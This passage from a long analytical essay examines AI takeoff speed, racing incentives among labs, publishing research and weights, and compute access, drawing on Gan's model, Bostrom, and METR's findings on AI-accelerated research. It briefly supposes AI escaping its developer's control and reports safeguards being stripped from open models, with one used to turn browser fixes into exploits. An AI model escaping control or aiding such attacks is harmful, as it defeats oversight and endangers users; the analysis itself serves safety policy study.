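Suppose the leader in the first row publishes everything and loses its six-month lead. If takeoff lasts one month, the careless rival finishes in month 1, before the careful developer has begun, so publication has made the first superintelligence unsafe. If takeoff lasts five years, the rival finishes in month 60 and the careful developer in month 63. Publication has put the careful developer three months behind instead of three months ahead, but that matters much less when several developers have similar AIs.

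A slow takeoff also leaves time for openness to help, since giving everyone their own AI can prevent a monopoly only if people can use those AIs before events move beyond anyone's control. But Alexander pointed out that governments would have more time as well. If a company became, say, a quarter as powerful as the government, the government would probably act, unless the company's power was growing too quickly for it to respond. So a slow takeoff makes openness less dangerous, but perhaps also less necessary.

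A slow takeoff lowers the stakes of the race but does much less to relieve the pressure to cut corners. In the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to test their AIs, finishing first was worth 10, and each untested AI did 3 worth of harm to each developer. Suppose a slow takeoff makes both numbers a fifth as large, because the winner no longer takes everything and other people can contain a faulty AI. The prize is then 2 and the harm 0.6. If its rival tests, a developer gets 1 by testing and 1.4 by skipping the tests, so both developers still skip them.

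A slow takeoff could even increase the pressure to skip safety tests. When the prize was 10 and the harm was 6, neither developer had a reason to skip the tests if the other ran them. If people have time to prevent half the damage, but the market is worth as much as before, the harm falls to 3 and each developer does better by skipping the tests, whatever the rival does. The pressure eases only if the prize shrinks by more than the harm. With a prize of 4 and a harm of 3, a developer whose rival tests gets 2 by testing and 1 by skipping.

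Rivals in a slow takeoff have more opportunities to respond to each other. A developer that expects several more years of competition has more to lose by provoking its rivals, as in the repeated game that Abraham and colleagues studied.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The speed of takeoff depends largely on how much AI contributes to its own improvement. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the increase may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes.

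When AI completes more research tasks, research as a whole doesn't speed up by the same amount. If AI did half the work ten times as fast and the other half no faster, a project would take 0.5 + 0.05 = 55% of the original time, a speed-up of 1.8. Even if AI did its half instantly, the speed-up would only be 2. Tasks that are hard to automate and a shortage of compute could both hold back progress in this way, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), which covers an earlier OpenAI report. The researchers who developed GPT-6 Astra's initial training credited people with all its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

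OpenAI's overall progress seems to have accelerated only slightly. Its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of a capability index, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, estimates that frontier models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, but the two figures cover different periods and possibly different models.

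The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. If so, developers can speed up without waiting for new data centres, which removes one of the easier objections to Alexander's argument.

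Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This is consistent with a speed-up of 1.9, since much of the research may still proceed at the old pace, but the staff may also be overestimating. METR (2026) had warned in a review that May that an earlier survey at Anthropic provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic itself wrote in *When AI builds itself* that an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstated the real gain.

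METR's finding is limited to what KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes as "well specified tasks", which are easier to score than most research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that the acceleration is also clear only when the data include unreleased models. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of them, so outsiders can't check the part of the study most relevant to whether improvements are getting harder to find. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

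In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than well-known forecasts implied. Naam thinks this is because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. The argument uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable details, so it doesn't directly contradict METR.

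Progress can also be so uneven that extending a recent trend gives a misleading forecast. OpenAI has published measurements of how well its models predict unseen text after their initial training. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, but a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that OpenAI's measurement method might have produced this pattern.

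If AI doubled the speed of research and the speed-up stayed constant, a five-year takeoff would last two and a half years. For takeoff to last days or months, the speed-up would have to keep growing. A constant speed-up could still affect the race if only some developers had it. A laboratory that made two years' progress in one year would gain a 12-month lead over an equally advanced rival that continued at the old pace.

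### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions sharply after METR's study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If there is no deliberate slowdown, all of them think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. Under the same assumption, they put the chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

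These forecasts are partly about takeoff speed. The first milestone is near the start of takeoff, although an AI could be a superb AI researcher before it reached human level at everything else, and the second is near the end. If both arrive in 2027, they will be less than a year apart, which would be a fast takeoff or close to one by the definitions used here.

Most of the group's methods, however, estimate only the date of the first milestone. Simply extending recent trends gives dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group's own model, which includes the effect of AI on research, gives a median of February 2027 if the current speed-up is 1.7. The date is later if the speed-up was only 1.2 in May, because that implies slower growth than the model otherwise uses. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks because several of them depend on data about Anthropic from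 the same short period.

The group's earlier forecasts also show how uncertain this is. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's predictions had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they inferred three months later. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz thinks the chance of one arriving in 2027 is below 50%, but not far below.

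## Publishing AI research and model weights

Publishing methods or model weights can make a careful developer lose the lead it needs for safety work. But if developers are hurrying because each hopes to pull ahead, publication could remove their reason to hurry. Which effect is larger depends mainly on who else would use the published work and how soon they would get it.

### The case against publishing

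Alexander began his Slate Star Codex essay with an invented history. In the 1920s, a group of wealthy intellectuals fear that one country will control the world's uranium and rule everyone else with atomic bombs. They discover a bomb that needs no uranium and can be built by anyone from the parts of a Model T engine, but a slight mistake in building it destroys half the planet. To prevent a monopoly, they send instructions to every household, and within a week the whole planet is destroyed.

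Publishing a design can lead to a catastrophe even if nobody means harm, because one mistake is enough and a mistake becomes more likely as more people use the design. If 10 people download it and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 10%. With 100 people, it is 63%. A developer can choose whom it hires and sells to, but once it publishes a file, it can't choose who downloads it or get the copies back.

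Alexander also thought that people exaggerated the opposite danger, that one company would control AI. Many people once feared that Microsoft would take over the internet, but Apple and Google outcompeted it. The comparison holds only if a company with the best AI would be as easy to overtake as one with the best-selling operating system, which is doubtful if the AI also does the company's research.

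### The case for many AIs

When Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering Dr. Evil, Altman answered that people already protect themselves against someone like that, because most people are good and can together contain the rest. He expected a great many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried more about a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Musk added that AI should be widespread and, as far as possible, an extension of individual human will.

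OpenAI's founding statement, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The word "safely" left room for the retreat from openness that Sutskever proposed a few weeks later. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data, training method and hardware. According to Futurism, it cited both competition and safety. Supporters of openness worry partly because outsiders can't easily tell how much of a laboratory's secrecy serves each purpose.

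Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values. Similar fears came up in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading companies to slow down. In replies collected by The Indian Express, Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the proposal but said that a handful of entities must not control the frontier, and that both closed and open models should be able to thrive. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said that nobody would solve AI safety behind the closed doors of a few laboratories. Aidan Gomez of Cohere called the leading developers' request for looser competition rules "a cartel by any other name". All three companies either compete with those developers or depend on open models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

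Altman's argument is strongest where people can control their AIs and some of them have bad intentions. It holds only if the well-meaning majority can stop an attack, or at least recover from one. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives the example of an engineered microbe that is cheap to make and extremely expensive to defend against. If such a weapon exists, adding well-meaning people doesn't help, and each additional person who could make it adds to the danger.

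The argument is weaker if the problem is AI that nobody controls. Bostrom points out that competition among humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet with them. Many AIs might likewise keep each other in check without keeping people safe. They might also all fail in the same way, since laboratories that share code and algorithms will tend to build AIs with the same flaws. And if a balance between several AIs did make people safer, a single developer could build several AIs and match their abilities more carefully than rivals would.

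### What a developer can publish

Bostrom considers different kinds of openness separately. A laboratory can, for instance, publish its safety methods but keep its algorithms secret, and the effects of its choice may differ between now and when superintelligence is close. The table summarises his conclusions.

| What the developer publishes | Near term | When superintelligence is close |
|---|---|---|
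| Science, algorithms and code | Good, because more people can use them | Probably bad for safety, because rivals are closer together |
| Safety methods | Good | Good, if they reveal little else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Good | Mixed, because others can prepare but may also race harder |
| Goals and governance | Good | Good, because rivals have less to fear from each other's success |

In the near term, nearly any openness spreads useful technology at little cost. Over a somewhat longer period, its effect on the speed of research is harder to predict. Openness leads companies to invest less in ideas they can't profit from, but also to repeat less of each other's work. Bostrom's best guess is that a single developer who chooses openness speeds up progress, while a rule that imposes openness on everyone could speed it up or slow it down.

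His main long-term worry is that a close race takes away the leader's chance to pause. Suppose the safety work for an advanced AI takes six months and can't begin until the rest of the AI is finished. A leader less than six months ahead would lose its lead by doing the work. A leader in a close race would also lose its lead if a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far enough ahead can accept a slow AI for a while, perhaps until it finds a better safety method or persuades other countries to cooperate.

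Publication also helps small groups more than large ones when ideas are the main obstacle. Bostrom sketches a simple model in which building AGI takes several key ideas. Suppose it takes three, and a lone researcher has a 2% chance of having each one. The chance of having all three is then 8 in a million. A team of ten such researchers has an 18% chance of having each idea and a 0.6% chance of having all three, so it is about 765 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If someone else has published two of the ideas, the team is only about nine times as likely to succeed. Because there are many more small groups than large ones, publication makes it more likely that a careless group finishes first.

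But openness also lets outsiders check a laboratory's safety work. Bostrom thinks developers can more easily fool themselves about whether their AI is safe than about what it can do, because they get more objective feedback about its abilities. Outsiders may also care more about safety than about the developer's profits. If rivals trust each other to share the benefits of AI, they have less reason to put speed before safety, just as lower enmity made the race safer in Armstrong's model.

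A laboratory could try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing early and becoming secretive later, as Sutskever proposed in 2016. Bostrom sees the attraction, because research published long before AGI will probably have spread anyway by the time it matters. But a laboratory that can stop sharing whenever it likes hasn't committed to sharing AGI, so its openness does little to reassure anyone who fears a monopoly.

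### The value of a month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, concludes that if every laboratory published its findings immediately, all of them would slow down. This seems to contradict Alexander's conclusion.

Gan, an economist, models three equally capable laboratories that start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses a fixed 5% of its compute for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and customers. A catastrophe caused by any laboratory destroys all three businesses. If there is no catastrophe, one laboratory also wins a prize for commercial leadership, and finishing early improves a laboratory's chances of winning it.

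Slowing down by a month lets safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability, which makes all the later levels less dangerous. But the laboratories also spend longer exposed to the dangerous AIs they already have. Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month, V, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, H. H is the sum of the hazards over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

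When the laboratories spend half their compute on capability research, an extra month lowers H by about 0.11 through safety knowledge and raises it by about 0.03 through exposure. V is therefore about 0.08 (8.3% a month before rounding). The extra month would reduce a 75% chance of catastrophe to about 73%. V falls as the laboratories slow down, because there is less danger left to remove. If safety researchers learned nothing during the delay, V would be negative and slowing down would be pointless.

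### The racing hurdle

A laboratory agrees to a month of delay only if V is high enough to outweigh what it gives up. Gan calls the minimum V the hurdle. It depends on the number of laboratories (N), the monthly rate at which they discount future profits (r), how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize (κ), and the prize as a share of the industry's total value (π). Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5.

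Suppose one laboratory considers finishing a month earlier while its rivals keep to their plans.

1. It gets its profits a month sooner, which is worth r, or 0.25%.
2. It becomes more likely to win the prize, which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N, or 2.5%.
3. The danger rises by only V/N, because the other two laboratories' AIs are no more dangerous than before.

The laboratory stops speeding up when the added danger equals the gain, so V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the racing hurdle:

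V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With Gan's numbers, this comes to about 8.3% a month. The cost of waiting for profits accounts for 0.25 percentage points, another 0.50 arises because each laboratory's delay removes only a third of the danger, and 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

If a common rule delays all three laboratories, the danger falls by the full V and no laboratory's chance of winning changes. The hurdle is then only r, or 0.25% a month. A laboratory racing without such a rule demands 33 times as much safety for each month of delay. The table shows the results.

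| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Laboratories can still do research with a 0.06% share of their compute, because Gan assumes that each laboratory's compute doubles every six months. By month 69, 0.06% of a laboratory's compute is more than the laboratory had in total at the start.

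Gan presents these as scenarios rather than forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend exactly half their compute on capability research, so the 7.5% is how strong the contest would have to be to explain that split. With this κ, a one-year lead over two equal rivals gives a laboratory a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. That seems plausible, though nobody has measured it.

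If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the racing hurdle is only 1.7% a month. The contest then accounts for 44% of the gap between racing and the common rule, down from 65%. These shares are averages over the two possible orders of removing the contest and removing the laboratories' neglect of their rivals' share of the danger.

### More laboratories, one careful laboratory and safety audits

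The hurdle rises with the number of laboratories, from 5.0% a month with two to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. In Gan's main scenario, two laboratories take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four take less than 15 months, with an 81% chance. This fits the earlier findings of Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

One careful laboratory lowers the chance of catastrophe much less than a rule that all three follow. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that all three could achieve together.

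Requiring more safety work helps, but the laboratories cancel out some of the benefit. If all of them have to spend 25% of their compute on safety, they put the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54%. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety spending would lower it to 4%. The laboratories also offset some of the benefit of better safety research. If each month of it produced 25% more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63% at the old speed, but the laboratories would speed up and bring it back up to 66%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

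### Why complete publication removes the reason to race

Now suppose all three laboratories publish every finding about AI capabilities as soon as they make it. They then always have the same AI. A laboratory that does extra research advances its rivals as much as itself, so it can't improve its chance of winning the prize.

Publication also makes each laboratory take account of all the danger it creates. When research was secret, a laboratory that finished a month earlier made only its own AI more dangerous. With shared research, it can finish earlier only if the others do too, which makes all three AIs more dangerous. Suppose V is 3% a month. With secret research, finishing a month earlier adds 1% in danger and gains the laboratory 2.75%, so it speeds up. When research is shared, the added danger is 3% and the gain is 0.25%, so it slows down. The hurdle falls to r, and the laboratories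 keep the same pace as under the common rule without anyone setting a speed limit.

A company has less reason to invest in research if its rivals get its discoveries for free. Economists often count this against openness, and Bostrom mentions it as a possible drawback of forcing everyone to be open, because it would delay useful technology. In Gan's model, the laboratories are doing research that might kill everyone, so the same delay is a benefit.

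Gan's result depends on all the laboratories publishing. If only one does, its rivals can use its findings while keeping their own secret, and they still have a strong incentive to race. In 2016, OpenAI had to decide whether to publish when other developers published a good deal but nobody had to publish everything, so Gan's result doesn't show that Sutskever was wrong.

### The careless downloader

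Gan's model has three laboratories that are equally careful and equally afraid of a catastrophe, and no one else can join the race. It therefore leaves out Dr. Amoral and the other outsiders Alexander was worried about.

Gan's formula for research time can give a rough idea of what an outsider would change. Suppose the three laboratories publish everything and slow down, so that they would finish in month 69. The outsider, who isn't worried about safety, downloads their AI at the start and spends all his compute on capability research. If he has 1% as much compute as one laboratory, and it grows as quickly as theirs, he finishes in about month 46. With only 0.1%, he still finishes first, in about month 65. So little compute is enough partly because Gan assumes diminishing returns, where quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress. The laboratories could speed up in response,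 but then they would be racing again.

Publication could still be safer than a secret race if such an outsider is unlikely to exist. Suppose his AI would certainly cause a catastrophe and the laboratories wouldn't respond to him. If the risk of catastrophe is 75% in a secret race and 6% with publication when he doesn't exist, publication is safer as long as the chance that he exists is below about 73%. If a secret race carries only a 25% risk, that chance has to be below about 22%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether any such outsider would have the hardware. The comparison also favors publication, because it assumes that every laboratory shares everything at once.

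Alexander's argument also has a gap, because the possibility of getting a lead like Dr. Good's drives the contest in Gan's model, and each laboratory that keeps its findings secret gives the others another reason to hurry. If all the laboratories in a secret race are as closely matched as Gan's, Dr. Good may never get a lead.

A shared limit on development speed would slow the laboratories as much as publication would, without giving their research to outsiders. If they could agree on a limit and enforce it, they would have little reason to publish as a way of slowing down. Publication would also need some enforcement, because a laboratory that withheld a few discoveries could pull ahead of rivals that shared everything.

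Gan names this kind of private research as one way real publication falls short of the ideal. Delay in publishing is another. With Gan's numbers, a laboratory that stays four months ahead of two equal rivals has a 40% chance of winning the prize instead of 33%, which restores some of the incentive to race. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

The speed of takeoff matters here too. If takeoff at full speed would last less than about 13 months, Gan's laboratories never choose to spend half their compute on capability research, however strong the contest. Gan instead keeps κ at 7.5% and finds that they race even harder, and that a common rule would still prevent most of the danger in a nine-month takeoff. But Alexander was thinking of a takeoff that might last a month. In a takeoff that short, publication would have to reach every laboratory within days to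 remove the contest, and a careless outsider would need to stay ahead for only a few weeks.

### How far behind open models are

Several groups have estimated how many months open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's estimates since 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on short hacking tasks. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit that makes Firefox, based on the length of tasks models can complete. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news report, covers a comparison by the engineer Sebastian Raschka.

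| Estimate by | What it measures | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | mid-2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General capability | December 2026 | about 3 months |

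In Raschka's comparison, the best open model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, scored 368, and its predecessor had reached 337 about three months earlier. The estimates of general capability show little sign that the gap between open and closed models is closing or widening. The two estimates for hacking use different tests, so they don't show that the gap in hacking grew during 2026. On its own tests, AISI found that this gap had narrowed since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months.

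A four-month gap can still be considerable. Epoch AI found that it was about as large as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The true gap is probably larger than the scores suggest. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. Raschka also counts only publicly available closed models, so the comparison leaves out any more capable models that laboratories keep for themselves.

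Open weights are a kind of openness that Bostrom's list didn't include. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, none with a full account of the training data. A rival laboratory can study and adapt such a model, but it learns less than it would from complete publication. Alexander's Dr. Amoral doesn't need the full account, because the weights already give him a working AI. Releasing weights therefore creates much of the danger that worried Alexander, but does less than complete publication to remove the contest in Gan's model.

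Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove these safeguards from open models. In October 2026, Epoch AI showed that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. The fixes were public, but users hadn't yet received the updates. The model produced attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. This is a difficult case for the view that many AIs will protect people, because the attacker and the defenders had the same information and the attacker could use it first.

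US laboratories can't close this channel just by keeping their own work secret, since Chinese companies make most of the leading open models. Amodei estimated in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Epoch AI's October estimate for open models is at the short end of that range. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM, believes developers should make the most advanced abilities as widely available as they can.

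The gap between the leader and open models also limits how long a careful leader can wait. If open models are four months behind and a careless developer has the hardware to build on them, a leader that pauses for Bostrom's six months of safety work will lose its lead two months before it finishes.

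## Whether broad access to compute makes outcomes worse

A careless developer who downloads published methods still needs the hardware to use them. Sutskever's last premise was that somebody unscrupulous would have an overwhelming amount of it. As chips get cheaper and training gets more efficient, more people fit that description every year. But cheaper compute also helps careful developers, and many people would rather have advanced AI controlled by several parties than by one.

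### A falling threshold

At any given time, a skilled developer would need some minimum amount of compute to build an unsafe AGI. Nobody knows how much that is, but it falls as researchers find better methods. If a safe AGI needs k times as much compute, every developer will have enough to build an unsafe AGI before it has enough to build a safe one.

The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute improves capability, since the models within a family differ in size but share the same training methods. They attributed the remaining improvement to better algorithms.

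At that rate, a safe AGI comes within a developer's budget 12 × ln k / ln 6 months after an unsafe one. The wait is about 7 months if k is 3 and about 15 months if k is 10. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows k and the trend for today's models may not hold for AGI.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year, depending on which Llama family they used. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined 44-fold gain in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. The experiment covered only the initial training of small models, so it excludes developers' gains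 from reinforcement learning. The table shows how long a developer with a fixed amount of compute would wait at different rates of improvement.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Wait if k = 3 | Wait if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 21 months | 43 months |
| 3-fold | 12 months | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 7 months | 15 months |
| 20-fold | 4 months | 9 months |

Developers have different amounts of compute, however. Suppose k is 10, efficiency grows sixfold a year, and a careful leader has 20 times as much compute as a careless rival. The leader will have enough compute to build a safe AGI about four and a half months before the rival has enough to build an unsafe one. If the leader has only 5 times as much compute, the rival will be first by the same margin. When compute is the only obstacle and everyone has the same algorithms, the careful developer wins if it has more than k times as much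 compute as its rival. Giving more people large amounts of compute shrinks the careful developer's advantage.

### More developers, more chances

Broad access also raises the number of developers who could build an unsafe AGI. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of being reckless enough to do it. The chance that at least one is that reckless is 23% with 5 developers and 79% with 30.

If the number of developers who can afford an AGI is inversely proportional to the compute it takes, a sixfold gain in efficiency over a year would raise that number from 5 to 30. On the same assumption, by the time the original five can afford a safe AGI, k times as many developers can afford an unsafe one. If k is 3, that makes 15 developers and a 54% chance that at least one of them is reckless. If k is 10, it makes 50 developers and a 92% chance. These percentages don't depend on how fast algorithms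 improve, because faster progress shortens the wait for safe AGI by the same factor that it speeds up the arrival of newcomers. Only a smaller difficulty gap would lower them.

The 5% is invented, and the calculation assumes that each developer's attitude is independent of the others', even though developers read the same research and hire each other's staff. If they all shared one opinion about the danger, the chance that at least one was reckless would be 5% however many there were. Newcomers may also differ from the first five. They might have fewer safety staff and attract less scrutiny, or they might lack the skill to use the compute they can afford.

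### Hardware overhang

Compute affects the speed of takeoff as well as the number of people who could start one. A hardware overhang is existing compute, idle or in other use, that developers could switch to AI as soon as they had the right method. Suppose one copy of an AGI needs 1,000 chips to run. A developer with 10,000 chips can start with 10 copies working as researchers and has to build data centres to run more, while a developer with a million chips can run 1,000 copies on the first day.

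Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a real overhang. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and their factories could easily switch to AI designs. The world's supply of AI compute has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. That growth took more than four years because the overhang consisted largely of factories, which still had to make the chips. Finished chips in working data centres would be much quicker to redirect.

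A long pause could create an overhang of that second kind. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project worries that an agreement to slow AI could collapse after chip production had continued, so that developers would resume racing with perhaps 10 or even 100 times as much compute. Gan assumed in the model of the three laboratories that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress. On that assumption, a takeoff that would have lasted 24 months before the agreement would last 7.6 months with 10 times the compute and 2.4 months with 100 times. If such an agreement breaks down, Kokotajlo's group wants governments to destroy the data centres built since it began.

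Even without a pause, a company can free up compute by turning away customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for auditing how companies divide their compute, gives the example of a company that uses 20% of its compute for capability research when it is holding back and 66% when it isn't. Going from 20% to 66% would more than triple its research compute and, on Gan's assumption, speed up progress by a factor of 1.8.

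An overhang can't build up if compute is the main constraint on AI, since developers then use every chip as it arrives. It is a concern when the main constraint is a missing idea. Broad access to compute then makes the problem worse, because whoever has the idea is more likely to have the hardware already or be able to rent it immediately.

### Cheaper compute also helps the leaders

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call the falling cost of reaching a given level of AI capability the access effect. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They argue that there is also a performance effect, in which the same money buys a better AI. The developers who spend most benefit from this too, so they can stay ahead while others reach their earlier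 level.

Suppose a large developer first reaches a dangerous capability in month 0, and efficiency grows sixfold a year for everyone. A company with a tenth of the compute reaches it in month 15, and a small group with a thousandth of the compute in month 46. The large developer therefore has more than a year to warn others and prepare defences. By month 15, it can also train an AI that would have taken ten times its compute at the start. It can use its better AI to find security holes before weaker AIs can exploit them. Leaders have also tended to increase their spending faster than other developers and to keep their best algorithms to themselves, which lengthens the delay for everyone else.

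There are exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, so a small laboratory might be the first to build a dangerous biological model. A leader can also fail to notice what its own AI can do. And some attacks are much easier to carry out than to defend against. Even a very good protein model may not be enough to find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a slightly worse model.

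The reply also weakens when an AI can't do much better than its rivals at the task that matters. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and leaders had little left to gain. Loss of control may work in a similar way. If every AI above a certain level can escape its developer, a careless group only has to reach that level for its AI to be able to escape, even if another group's AI is far more capable.

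Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that uncontrollable AI is a hard case for their argument. An AI that its developer can't control is not much use for defence. Leaders who put safety before capability let others close the gap. If leaders stop altogether, the access effect continues. At a sixfold efficiency gain per year, a 15-month pause erases a tenfold advantage in compute, provided the followers' algorithms keep improving.

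### What remains of the replies in a fast takeoff

If takeoff lasts years, there are three decent reasons to worry less about broad access. Leaders find the dangers early, defenders have time to use those findings, and rivals keep any one developer from becoming too powerful.

In a takeoff that lasts a month, the leader still reaches AGI first, but discovering the danger helps only if it happens before takeoff begins. A large compute advantage remains valuable because it gives a careful leader room to do the extra work that safety requires. That is an argument for concentrating compute with a careful developer, but concentration offers no protection if Dr. Amoral has the most compute.

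Defence also fares badly, because nobody can redesign a country's computer networks in a month. Some precautions could be in place beforehand, such as the controls on laboratory equipment and checks on synthetic DNA orders that Pilz and colleagues mention. These would make it harder to turn a dangerous idea into a pathogen, no matter whose AI came up with it. They would stop some malicious people, but relying on them against a superintelligence would be optimistic.

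The fear of concentrated power seems the most serious reply in a fast takeoff, since the winner might have the world's only superintelligence. But broad access is a poor remedy. Having 30 contestants instead of 5 gives more people a chance of winning, but there is still only one winner, and the larger group is more likely to include a careless contestant.

Kokotajlo thinks it would be terrible for a few chief executives, or one president, to control armies of AIs much smarter than people, and he wants other companies and countries to catch up with the leaders. But he wants this to happen under a verified limit on the pace of development, with all AI research in the open. His case for spreading AI assumes that governments have already ruled out a fast takeoff.

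### When dearer compute makes a race safer

The price of compute also changes how existing competitors behave. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager model developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. Its performance, p, and its safety, s, are

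p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

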